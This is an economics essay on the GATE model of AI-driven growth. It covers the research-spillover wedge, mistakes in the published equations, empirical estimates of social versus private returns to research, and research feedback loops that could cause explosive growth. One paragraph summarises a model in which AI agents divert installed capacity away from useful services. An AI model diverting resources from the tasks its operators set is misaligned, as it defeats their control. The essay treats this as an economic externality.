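The starting values give the equations a more concrete form. GATE attributes the initial 70% growth in software efficiency to research spending of $5 billion a year. S starts at 1, so

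g_S = 70% × S^(−φ_S) × (I_S / $5 billion)^0.14

Increasing spending a hundredfold, to $500 billion, would raise initial growth only to 133%. The starting budget for hardware is $100 billion a year.

Both budgets are rough guesses. The software figure is based on 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. For hardware, Epoch AI started from the $17.5 billion Intel spent on research in 2022 and assumed a pattern for how spending declines across about a hundred companies.

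λ is the product of two numbers. Research on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data, suggested that progress rises with research labour to the power 0.4. Epoch AI then multiplied this exponent by 0.35 because some of any extra money goes to higher prices rather than more research. Under this assumption, doubling the budget buys only about 27% more research labour.

### A planner who underestimates research

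With the wedge switched on, the planner believes that only 1/ξ of research spending counts:

believed growth = θ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (I/ξ)^λ

ξ is 8 by default, and users can set it anywhere from 2 to 20. The same value applies to hardware and software, even if companies find it easier to keep the benefits of one than of the other. Potlogea and Ho used a wedge of 10 in their simulations, which is also a convenient number for working through the arithmetic.

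A planner with a wedge of 10 thinks 70% software growth costs $50 billion a year when it costs $5 billion. At the actual budget of $5 billion, this planner expects growth of 51%. If both rates held for five years, software would become 14 times as efficient, but the planner would have prepared for it to become less than 8 times as efficient.

The software first finds the best plan for the whole simulation under the planner's mistaken belief, then simulates the economy with the true equations while the planner sticks to that plan. The planner never learns, no matter how much faster technology improves than expected. This is odd, because in the uncertainty add-on the planner discards a wrong belief about automation as soon as a trained system disproves it.

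The GATE paper considers letting the planner make a new plan each year. According to the paper, this planner would be constantly surprised and would want to change the plan every time, but solving the model repeatedly would take far more computing. Re-planning would let the planner respond to the extra output and efficiency, but if it did not learn, it would still undervalue research.

The plan adjusts in one way if the economy grows faster than planned. The developers describe the planner's choices as shares of output and computing power, so the same shares would then provide more resources for research. This probably makes the wedge slightly weaker than it would be under a plan fixed in dollars.

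GATE's planner underestimates how much technology will improve, so the wedge can distort decisions that have nothing to do with spillovers. For example, a planner who expects chips to improve slowly has less reason to wait for better ones. Real companies don't usually make this forecasting mistake. A company that expects rivals to copy its algorithm can still know how much the algorithm will improve performance. It can also expect to benefit from its rivals' discoveries and plan its chip purchases accordingly.

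### Why the effect is small

In GATE, a wedge of 10 cuts the believed return on research by 28%, rather than 90%, because progress scales with spending to the power of 0.14. A tenth of the spending still produces 10^(−0.14), or 72%, of the progress.

The effect on spending follows from the planner's choice of budget. Let V be the value of faster efficiency growth, and let k stand for everything else in the growth equation. If V doesn't change, the planner chooses I to maximise

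V × k × (I/ξ)^λ − I

The best budget is the one at which the last dollar of research seems to return exactly a dollar:

λ × V × k × ξ^(−λ) × I^(λ−1) = 1

Solving for I shows that the wedge multiplies research spending by ξ^(−λ/(1−λ)). With ξ at 10 and λ at 0.14, this is 10^(−0.163), or 0.69, so spending falls by about 31%. True growth in efficiency depends on actual spending and is multiplied by 0.69^0.14, or 0.95, so this growth falls by only about 5%.

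In economics, a wedge usually means something else. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) defines the research wedge as the difference between the social and private returns to a little more research. If investors capture a tenth of the social return, they correctly predict the progress but value it at V/10. They therefore maximise

(V/ξ) × k × I^λ − I

Here the wedge multiplies research spending by ξ^(−1/(1−λ)). When ξ is 10, this factor is 10^(−1.163), or 0.069, so spending falls by about 93%. Efficiency growth falls by about 31%, since 0.069^0.14 is 0.69.

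We can check both answers by calculating the return on one more dollar of research. When spending is at 69% of its best level, another dollar returns $1.38. GATE's planner believes the return is 72% of that, or $1, and so has no reason to spend more. When spending is at 6.9% of its best level, another dollar returns $10, but an investor who captures a tenth of that gets $1 and also stops there. The second economy therefore leaves far more valuable research unfunded.

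| Wedge (ξ) | Fall in spending, GATE's wedge | Fall in growth, GATE's wedge | Fall in spending, usual wedge | Fall in growth, usual wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1.6% | 55% | 11% |
| 8 (default) | 29% | 4.6% | 91% | 29% |
| 10 | 31% | 5.1% | 93% | 31% |
| 20 | 39% | 6.6% | 97% | 39% |

If the reductions lasted, ten years of technological progress would take about ten and a half years with GATE's wedge of 10 and about fourteen and a half with the usual wedge of 10.

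No setting within GATE's range produces a wedge close to the usual value of 10. ξ would have to be about 140 for the planner to undervalue research by half, and about 14 million for the planner to undervalue it by 90%.

These figures depend heavily on λ. At 0.4, the value before the adjustment for prices, GATE's wedge of 10 would cut research spending by 78% and efficiency growth by 46%. At 0.0625, the bottom of GATE's range, the same wedge would cut efficiency growth by only 1%. The higher value could become relevant if AI systems took over much of the research, because λ would probably be higher if money could buy more research without bidding up researchers' pay.

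### What a subsidy would do

Golub recommended studying wedges in GATE as taxes and subsidies on the planner's choices. He thought they could have large effects on timelines because investment now affects how much the economy can invest later. A wedge that slows efficiency growth by 5% is a weak test of that idea.

*Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* gives a formula for the subsidy that would correct the usual wedge, for research that companies pay for in ordinary money:

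subsidy rate = (social return − private return) / social return

If investors capture a tenth of the social return, the government would have to pay 90% of the cost of research. But with GATE's wedge of 10, a 28% subsidy would be enough, because the planner already takes 72% of the return into account.

The choice of wedge also changes the estimated effect of a partial correction. The GATE paper suggests using ξ to model subsidies and taxes on AI research. If a policy halves the wedge from 10 to 5 and V stays fixed, research spending rises by about 12% in GATE's version but more than doubles in the usual version. A user who reads ξ as an ordinary wedge could conclude that research subsidies have little effect, when the small increase comes mostly from where ξ appears in the equation.

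### Spending that escapes the wedge

The wedge applies only to research. The planner still counts the full benefit of buying chips and training AI systems, so most of what drives automation in GATE is unchanged. In reality, companies may also fail to capture the full value of a training run, since competitors can imitate the resulting system or learn from how it behaves.

A GATE simulation starts with yearly spending of $105 billion on hardware and software research and $200 billion on computing hardware. If hardware spending stayed the same, a 31% cut to research would reduce the total by 11%, and even a 93% cut would reduce it by only 32%. The planner immediately moves away from the starting amounts, so these percentages aren't estimates of what the model does, but they make it less surprising that Potlogea and Ho found almost no change in initial AI investment with the wedge alone.

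The calculations also hold V fixed, but V can change in the full model. Slower progress leaves the economy with less effective compute, which could make each further improvement more valuable. It could also delay automation and leave less output to invest. The planner might buy more chips to make up for weaker research, or fewer because the project looks less attractive. The fixed-value calculation therefore explains why the direct effect on research is modest, but estimating the full effect requires a simulation.

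A 5% change may also be hard to measure with the software. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results can contain optimisation errors, meaning the program may not find the planner's best plan. Someone comparing runs with and without the wedge could mistake some of this error for an effect of spillovers.

### Inconsistencies in the published equations

GATE's technical paper and its documentation print the same formula for the believed return to extra research spending:

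∂g/∂I = θ × λ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (I/ξ)^(λ−1)

This formula is missing a factor of 1/ξ. The planner believes that growth depends on (I/ξ)^λ. Increasing I by a dollar increases I/ξ by only 1/ξ of a dollar, so the correct derivative is

∂g/∂I = (1/ξ) × θ × λ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (I/ξ)^(λ−1)

The missing factor reverses the result. Research has diminishing returns, so if only a tenth of past spending counted, the next dollar that counted would be 7.2 times as productive. But only a tenth of each new dollar counts too, so the planner believes the return is 72% of its true value. The printed formula includes the first effect but omits the second. Under that formula, the planner would believe research is 7.2 times as productive at the margin as it really is and, with V fixed, would spend ten times as much on it instead of 31% less.

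The developers clearly intended the opposite, since they write that the wedge lowers research investment. The mistake might be only in the written formula, because the software searches for the best plan numerically and wouldn't necessarily use it.

The sources also disagree about whether the wedge lowers the true returns to research. In the two-step procedure, only the planner's belief is wrong, and research remains as productive as before. But Epoch AI's documentation states that the wedge also reduces the social returns, and calls this choice quite conservative. The technical paper's main text describes the wedge as directly reducing the productivity of research, while a footnote and an appendix describe a planner with a mistaken belief.

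If the true returns also fall, research is less productive and the planner is right to spend less on it. Spending still falls by 31%, but efficiency growth now falls by 31% instead of 5%, because the economy spends less and gets less from each dollar. Such a model would describe an economy with worse research opportunities, rather than one in which investors neglect good ones.

| Version, with ξ = 10 and V fixed | Research spending | True efficiency growth |
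|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief only (two-step procedure) | Falls 31% | Falls 5% |
| True returns fall too (documentation) | Falls 31% | Falls 31% |
| Printed derivative, true returns unchanged | Rises tenfold | Rises 38% |
| Investors capture a tenth of the social return | Falls 93% | Falls 31% |

Epoch AI also says that when the parameter is 5, research investment is "cut by 1/5th". This probably means that the planner counts spending as a fifth of its actual amount. Read literally, the phrase is nearly right for this value, because the formula for the mistaken-belief version gives a 23% fall in actual spending. The same wording would be wrong for a value of 10, which lowers spending by 31% rather than a tenth.

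GATE's technical paper and documentation also imply different values of φ, which affects the model even when the wedge is off. Studies of technological progress usually estimate the ratio λ/φ, which is about 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software in Epoch AI's calibration. The technical paper obtains φ by dividing 0.4 by these ratios but then uses 0.14 for λ in the growth equations, which reduces the ratios to about 1.8 and 0.44. The documentation lists 5.2 and 1.25 alongside a λ of 0.14, which implies much smaller values of φ.

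| Software research | φ in the technical paper (0.32) | φ implied by the documentation (0.112) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns, λ/φ | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Growth once software is 100 times as efficient, at the starting budget | 16% | 42% |
| Spending needed to keep growth at 70% by then | 37,000 times the starting budget | 40 times the starting budget |

The last two rows leave out the additional slowdown near the technical limit, but software progress is still far more expensive under the technical paper's values. The paper's hardware constant, θ_H = 0.192, can be reproduced only with λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.077, so the calibration used the same mixture of values as the table.

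φ doesn't appear in the formulas for the wedge's direct effect, so the 31% and 5% figures don't depend on which values are right. It does affect how much research is worth over the whole simulation, and so how far the full model might differ from those figures. The published text can't settle which wedge or which values of φ the software uses. The small change in initial investment that Potlogea and Ho report counts against the printed derivative, but is compatible with either version of the true returns.

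### Gaps that a single parameter leaves out

GATE's wedge can change how much the planner spends on research, but spillovers can also affect what kind of research companies do. In the growth model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), research companies use AI and choose how distant the ideas they combine are from each other. Combining more distant ideas brings larger profits if it works. It also opens up more opportunities for later researchers, who may then replace the company's product sooner.

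A company considers both effects but ignores what later discoveries will be worth to everyone else. Under certain conditions, companies therefore choose combinations that are too close together. A planner could improve welfare by making research slightly more adventurous without increasing the number of companies doing it. In this model, the gap between private and social returns results from companies' choices, so changes in competition or in the usefulness of AI could alter it. In GATE, ξ stays constant throughout the simulation, even if the market changes.

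Private investors can also value AI too highly. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors decide how much AI capacity to install, but AI agents decide how much of it goes into useful services. Installing more capacity changes wages and increases a risk that all investors share, and both changes lead the agents to divert more capacity to other ends. Each investor ignores this effect on everyone else, so private investors see a larger benefit from expansion than a planner who takes it into account.

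That gap has the opposite sign to the one in GATE, and it applies to AI capacity, which GATE's wedge does not affect. The technical paper suggests that users could explore overinvestment in research with ξ. A value below 1 would make the planner overvalue research, but the lowest permitted value is 2. Even if users could set ξ to 0.5, the fixed-value formula implies that research spending would rise by only about 12%. The exponent that weakens the wedge's effect when modelling underinvestment would therefore also make the wedge a poor way to model a race.

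## How large is the gap between private and social returns to AI research?

The GATE model only accepts values from 2 to 20 for the research wedge, ξ, so anyone who switches on the add-on has to assume that companies underinvest in research. *GATE* gives no estimate to support this range or the default of 8, and describes the wedge as highly uncertain.

Economists have estimated this gap for research in general. Their estimates range from less than 3 to about 45 when expressed as a ratio of social to private gains. Much of that spread arises because the studies measure different things, and the estimates closest to a wedge in the usual sense are near the bottom of the range.

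### Learning from neighbours and losing customers to them

When a company does more research, other companies may learn from it or lose customers to it. These effects are hard to separate, because competitors often use similar technology. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated them by measuring how much companies patent in the same fields and how much they sell in the same industries. A company should become more productive when others that patent in its fields do more research, and less valuable when others that sell in its industries do.

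Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to 1,985 American companies, up from 705, with data up to 2015. A boom in one field could raise research and productivity together, so they also used differences in tax credits, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others. Their estimates give

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

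private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

Here 2.345 is the median ratio of a company's output to its research stock (its accumulated past research). A company's output rises by 0.015% when its own research stock grows by 1%, and by 0.231% when its technological neighbours do 1% more research. Its market value falls by 0.086% when its competitors do 1% more research, and Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this fall reflects lost output rather than lower prices.

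One more dollar of research therefore raises total output by about 58 cents a year and the company's own output by 14 cents, a ratio of 4.2. The 2013 study found a social return of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%, a ratio of 2.7.

About three quarters of the private return comes from business stealing, meaning sales taken from competitors. Without it, the company would gain only 3.5 cents a year, and the ratio would be 16. Business stealing narrows the gap because it gives companies a reason to do research regardless of its value to society. With these numbers, knowledge spillovers would have to be more than 80% weaker before companies did too much research.

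The estimates rest on the strong simplification that all companies are equally large and equally connected, and the sample includes only listed companies with patents. AI companies keep many of their methods secret or publish them without a patent, so patents are a poor guide to who learns from whom in AI.

Booms might also distort the results. Spillovers measured by companies' market values were 48% larger between 1995 and 2004 than in the late 1980s, and business stealing was 38% smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy companies during the dot-com boom. An earlier version of their paper, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4, but the 2019 version finds that both returns were broadly stable over 30 years.

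### How much more research would be worth doing?

Society should do more research until the next dollar returns no more than it would elsewhere. How much more depends on how quickly the return falls. Lucking and colleagues give a simple version of the relation, for models in which more research can't permanently raise the growth rate:

social return = σ × g / (research spending / output)

σ measures how strongly output responds to new ideas, and g is the long-run growth rate of ideas. Doubling research's share of output halves the return. If research returns 28% and other investments return 7%, society should therefore spend four times as much on research.

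*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) derives a more general version and concludes that optimal research spending is at least two to four times actual spending. If companies keep spending on research until their private return equals the return on other investments, the ratio of social to private returns is also at least two to four. Jones and Williams call this estimate conservative because they find that the standard statistical estimates of the social return are a lower bound.

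### Average benefits and the next dollar

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing spillovers between companies. Suppose the United States stopped all research for a year and then resumed the same projects. It would save a year's research budget, about 2.7% of GDP. But it would reach every later level of income a year late, which would make it about 1.8% poorer in each future year. With a discount rate of 5%, the benefit of a dollar of research is

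(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = $13.30

Failed projects and duplicated work are already counted in the cost, and one company's gain at another's expense cancels out in GDP. But the calculation credits research with all growth in income per person. If new ideas are useful only once companies have bought new equipment, and the equipment counts as a cost, the benefit per dollar falls to between $4.00 and $5.30. If research takes 20 years to pay off, it is $4.90. Counting better health and unmeasured product improvements raises the figure. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate and consider $10 or even $20 reasonable. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives the same range for a pound of research, £5 to £20.

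The figure of 13.3 is an average over all research, but a company setting its budget cares about the return on the next dollar. Using 13.3 as a wedge would therefore be a mistake. If progress rises with spending to the power λ, as in GATE, the next dollar produces λ times as much progress as the average dollar. GATE's default λ is 0.14, or 0.4 before adjusting for rising research costs.

| Average benefit of a dollar | Next dollar if λ is 0.4 | Next dollar if λ is 0.14 |
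|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $2.00 | $0.70 |
| $13.30 | $5.30 | $1.90 |
| $20.00 | $8.00 | $2.80 |

If companies spend on AI research until the next dollar earns them exactly a dollar, the last two columns are also ratios of social to private returns. In the $0.70 case, society is already spending too much. But the last column is probably too low, since it treats higher pay for researchers as a cost to society, even though the researchers receive it.

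Jones and Summers think the next dollar spent on research might be almost as productive as the average one, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted returns. If investors can't identify the best projects, those they reject should be about as good as those they fund. This argument is weaker when companies work on the same idea. A fifth laboratory testing the same training method adds little, even if nobody knew in advance whether it would work.

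William Nordhaus found that innovators in the post-war United States kept 2.2% of the surplus from innovation, according to Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004). This implies a smaller ratio of social to private returns than the 45 or so obtained by dividing 100 by 2.2, which is far outside GATE's range. The surplus is roughly what remains after subtracting the cost of innovation, which innovators also recover. If a dollar of research creates $13.30 of benefits, the surplus is $12.30, and innovators receive 27 cents of it plus their original dollar. The ratio of $13.30 to $1.27 is about 10. If the dollar creates $5 of benefits, the ratio is 4.6.

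| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Yearly social and private returns | 2.7 |
| Lucking and colleagues | Yearly social and private returns | 4.2 |
| Jones and Williams | Best and actual research spending | At least 2 to 4 |
| Jones and Summers | Benefit and cost of the next dollar, if λ is 0.4 | 2 to 8 |
| Nordhaus | Total benefits and innovators' receipts, if a dollar creates $5 to $13.30 | 5 to 10 |

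Yearly returns can understate the gap if private benefits fade faster than social ones. A company's knowledge becomes less valuable to the company as rivals copy it, but the copies remain useful to everyone else. Suppose the private return of 13.6 cents shrinks by 5% a year while the social return of 57.7 cents lasts forever. With a discount rate of 5%, the dollar of research is worth $1.36 to the company and $11.54 to society. The ratio of social to private value is therefore 8.5, compared with 4.2 for the yearly returns.

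A wedge of 8 is therefore a high but defensible reading of this evidence if "wedge" has its usual economic meaning. GATE defines the wedge differently, so the same value has a much weaker effect in the model. With the value of research held fixed, an ordinary ratio of 4.2 would cut research spending by about 81% and slow efficiency growth by 21%. To produce the same effects in GATE, a user would have to set ξ to about 30,000.

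### How long AI developers keep a lead

AI research might have larger spillovers than the research in these studies. Companies and universities publish many of their methods, and researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Competitors can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, without paying for the research behind the better model. When a developer releases a model's weights, competitors can build on the model directly.

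The time followers take to catch up gives some idea of how large the gap is. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of its method, and charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind.

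Suppose an advance is worth $100 million a month to society for three years, until something better replaces it. Its developer keeps half the value until others catch up, and nothing afterwards.

| Length of lead | Developer's share | Social value divided by private value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $150 million | 24 |
| 6 months | $300 million | 12 |
| 12 months | $600 million | 6 |

With these assumptions, a lead of three months puts the ratio above GATE's maximum of 20. But a follower's model may match the leader's on tests without being as useful in practice, and some customers who have built products around one company's model stay when a rival catches up. A follower may also catch up through its own research rather than by copying, in which case the leader still loses sales but its work hasn't saved the follower anything.

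Competition also passes gains to users through lower prices. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used a survey to estimate how much money Americans would accept to give up generative AI for a month. They put the benefit to US users in 2024, beyond what those users paid, at $97 billion. By comparison, four leading developers had about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI. That revenue was about a fifteenth of the $104 billion total, before subtracting the developers' costs. Like Nordhaus's estimate, this is a share of total benefits, and the share could be very different for the next dollar of research. What people say they would accept is also a less reliable measure of value than what they actually pay.

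### When companies keep more of the gains

Secrecy lets a developer keep a lead for longer, but it narrows the gap between private and social returns partly by reducing what everyone else gains. If secrecy halved the knowledge spillovers in Lucking and colleagues' estimates and changed nothing else, the social return would fall from 58% to 31%, and the ratio of social to private returns would fall from 4.2 to 2.3. This smaller gap would be worse for society because research would do less good.

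Scale also helps developers profit from their research. A rival that knows how a leading model works may still lack the computing power to train one. Large companies can use a better algorithm on their own hardware without selling it. If an algorithm let the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's study do the same work with 1% less equipment, it would save them roughly $7.5 billion of the $755 billion they are forecast to spend in 2026. A company that owns a fifth of the equipment would save $1.5 billion even if it kept the algorithm secret, which may be enough to pay for the research.

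Companies that spend on this scale may expect to keep more of AI's value than they will. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's work, suggests that part of the dot-com bubble might have come from investors overestimating how much innovators could keep. Companies invest according to the share they expect to keep, so optimism can raise research spending towards the level that is best for society even as investors lose money. A measured ratio of 4 or 8 therefore does not by itself show that research is underfunded during a boom.

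Business stealing is probably strong in AI as well, at least where customers can switch models easily. If a new model is only slightly better than its rivals, most of its developer's revenue could come from customers who already had a similar service. The private return would then be high even though the model added little to total output.

### Races for a dominant position

Competition has a larger effect if one company can expect to take most of the market. In a review of GATE for Epoch AI, Golub compares the resulting overinvestment to a research subsidy, because companies spend more early on to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits.

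Suppose four laboratories compete for a market worth $100 billion to the winner, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total research spending. If each laboratory chooses its budget to maximise its own expected profit, it spends $18.75 billion, for a total of $75 billion. At that level of spending, another dollar of research improves a laboratory's chance of winning enough to raise its expected winnings by a dollar. If all four would have built the same system at the same time anyway, that extra dollar of research has no benefit to society.

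The example shows that companies can do too much research even when the winner keeps only a small part of the technology's value. If the system is worth $1 trillion to society and the winner keeps a tenth of that, the wedge appears to be 10, yet the last dollar each laboratory spends is still wasted. The share of total benefits that a developer keeps therefore can't show whether the next dollar of research is worth spending. Real races are probably less wasteful than the example, because more spending may bring the technology forward and the losers' discoveries don't disappear.

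A model with a single planner leaves out such races. *GATE* acknowledges that such a model also can't show how market concentration would affect whether companies hold back new capabilities or release them sooner. A company that became dominant might do either.

### Harms that investors do not pay for

All the ratios so far leave out most of the harm that AI research might do. Golub gives biological hazards, political instability and loss of control over weapons as examples. The companies that decide how much research to do don't receive all the benefits or bear all the costs. Golub therefore doesn't think it's obvious that AI research is underfunded, and thinks slowing it down might be good for society.

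If AI research had the spillovers and business stealing that Lucking and colleagues estimate for average research, the next dollar spent on it would raise total output by 44 cents a year more than it earned the company. The research would be overfunded only if that dollar also caused more than 44 cents of unpriced harm a year.

Most everyday harms are unlikely to meet that bar, but a small increase in the risk of catastrophe could. By the same figures, another $100 billion of AI research would bring society $44 billion a year beyond what companies gained. If that research raised the chance of permanently losing a tenth of world output, or about $11 trillion a year, by 0.4 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the $44 billion. If the catastrophe destroyed all output, an increase of 0.04 percentage points would be enough, even without counting the lives lost. Nobody can estimate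 the effect of a research budget on such risks that precisely, so we can't tell from the evidence on ordinary research whether the gap for AI is positive or negative.

GATE's add-on covers only positive spillovers. Potlogea and Ho take their simulations as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they say people should weigh this against the harms AI development imposes on others (negative externalities).

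No single value of ξ could represent these harms, because they depend on the kind of research. Work that makes AI systems easier to control could benefit everyone but earn its funder very little, while work that makes them better at designing pathogens could harm everyone but earn its funder a lot. A government that could tell the two apart would subsidise the control research and tax or restrict the pathogen research. The taxes and subsidies that Golub wants to add to GATE could also, for instance, favour investment that makes workers more productive over investment that makes AI more productive.

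## Can spillovers between fields of research speed up growth?

Companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research have less reason to pay for it. But the knowledge that spills over can make other research easier, which can raise growth for a given level of investment. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. If each field helps the other enough, progress in both could keep accelerating.

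### When a loop accelerates

Suppose a 1% improvement in software eventually makes chips 0.8% better, and a 1% improvement in chips makes software 0.9% better. A 1% improvement in software then leads to further software improvements of 0.72% (0.8 × 0.9), 0.52%, and so on. The additions shrink, and the total gain approaches 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6%.

If the software breakthrough instead made chips 1.5% better, the next software improvement would be 1.35%, and the one after that 1.82%. Progress would accelerate until something outside the loop stopped it. Acceleration therefore requires the strengths of the two links to multiply to more than 1, so a strong link in one direction can make up for a weak link in the other.

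GATE's research equations show what the strength of each link depends on. Progress in a technology is proportional to X^(−φ) × R^λ, where X is its efficiency and R is research input. Raising R by 1% speeds up progress by about λ% at first, but progress gets harder as efficiency rises, and the extra speed is gone once efficiency is λ/φ % higher than it would otherwise have been. So if 1% more effective compute raises research input by s%, it eventually raises efficiency by s × λ/φ %.

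For a fixed amount of spending on hardware, effective compute is proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency. Adding the gains in the two fields gives the strength of the whole loop, including the help that software gives to software research:

L = s_S × (λ/φ_S) + s_H × (λ/φ_H)

If L is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the loop multiplies an initial improvement by 1/(1 − L) and then fades.

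GATE's documentation and technical paper imply values of λ/φ on opposite sides of the threshold. The table is based on the assumption that s equals the share of research tasks that AI does.

| λ/φ for software and hardware | L if AI does all software research | L if AI also does 5% of hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 5.2 (documentation) | 1.25, accelerates | 1.51, accelerates |
| 0.44 and 1.8 (technical paper) | 0.44, fades | 0.53, fades |

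Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields. Their model is semi-endogenous, meaning that ideas get harder to find and growth fades unless research input keeps growing. They find that automation can overcome this through two feedback loops, a technological one between fields and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

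With the technical paper's values, the two loops together can make progress accelerate when neither would alone. If AI does all software research and 5% of hardware research, the technological loop has a strength of 0.53. Suppose 1% more effective compute also makes society rich enough to raise both research budgets by 0.25%, and research grows in proportion to its budget. The economic loop then has a strength of 0.25 × (0.44 + 1.8), or 0.56. The total is 1.09, just enough for progress to accelerate.

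In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which the equations give infinite output, so the model must stop describing a real economy before then. The result depends on some automation outside software, so it doesn't show that automating AI research alone would be enough. Trammell and Korinek, who review the theory, conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, which is why GATE can produce explosive growth without a technological feedback loop.

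### How fast the acceleration would be

A loop can pass the threshold and still accelerate slowly. If AI does all software research on a fixed amount of hardware, and software efficiency starts out growing at GATE's 70% a year, its growth rate is

g_S = 70% × S^(λ − φ)

The ratio of λ to φ determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly.

| λ | φ | λ/φ | Change in the growth rate of software efficiency |
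|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | Halves in about 8 years |
| 0.14 | 0.112 | 1.25 | Doubles in about 26 years |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | Doubles in about 9 years |

λ is low when extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for an explosion, which is whether algorithms have historically improved faster than the research inputs used to improve them. This is a test of the ratio λ/φ, so a loop could pass it and still take decades to speed up noticeably if research is hard to do in parallel.

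The table leaves out the jump in research input when AI first takes over. With a λ of 0.4 and a φ of 0.32, software efficiency would reach a singularity in about 18 years if nothing else changed. If automation immediately multiplied research input by 100, growth would start 6.3 times as fast and the singularity would come in about three years. Technical limits would stop this growth before the singularity in either case. But the calculation shows that the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation don't require unusual returns to research, as long as AI can do all the research.

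### Weak links in research

In the models discussed so far, plentiful AI labour on one research task could make up for scarce labour on another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones dropped this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which treats AI as a way of automating tasks in the production of both goods and ideas. They found that growth could explode if AI automated all of these tasks, but that bottlenecks might limit growth if some tasks still needed people.

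In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

Weak links change the value of s. With a substitution parameter (ρ) of −1, as in Jones and Tonetti's baseline, it becomes

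s = (f/n) / (f/n + 1 − f)

f is the share of research tasks that AI does, and n is how much more labour each of those tasks gets than each task left to people. The table shows the strength of the software loop alone, using the higher value of λ/φ, 1.25.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Equal labour per task | 10 times more AI labour | 100 times more AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
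| 90% | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When AI does 90% of the tasks, the loop's strength starts above the threshold. But the loop makes AI labour more plentiful, and its strength falls to 0.59 once there is ten times as much AI labour per task. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

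Jones and Tonetti use history to estimate how fast that might be. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving work to machines that keep improving. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more labour and capital can't explain) would have disappeared by 2023.

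Their model also includes a feedback loop, which they call a flywheel, in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in the whole private business sector, growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

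One weak point of the calibration is that it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Past automation may also be a poor guide to a technology that can do research itself. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's assumed dates for automation as too late. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then.

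The two papers differ less in theory than their projected dates suggest. Davidson and colleagues start from full automation of software research and work out what would follow, while most of the delay in Jones and Tonetti's projections is the time it takes to reach that point.

### What GATE leaves out

GATE includes an economic loop, because higher output lets the planner spend more on research, but it has no technological loop between fields. A dollar of chip or software research buys the same progress whether AI can do 10% of tasks or all of them.

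GATE also holds A, the general level of technology, constant, so the model leaves out inventions such as better batteries or medicines. *GATE* justifies this partly on the grounds that it already models progress in chips and algorithms in detail. The developers also wanted to keep the model simple and solvable with a reasonable amount of computing, and they say a future version could relax the assumption.

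Oddly, output per person would therefore eventually stop growing if AI stopped improving. The effect on an AI boom is smaller. If general technology normally raised productivity by 1% a year, and AI compressed 50 years of that progress into five, GATE's A would rise by 64%, and output would roughly double once the capital stock had caught up. On the same basis, increasing the share of tasks that are automated from 50% to 80% raises output about tenfold, if AI labour is unlimited and people can move freely between tasks. After full automation, though, a higher A would permanently raise the growth rate, because investment could then expand everything else in the economy.

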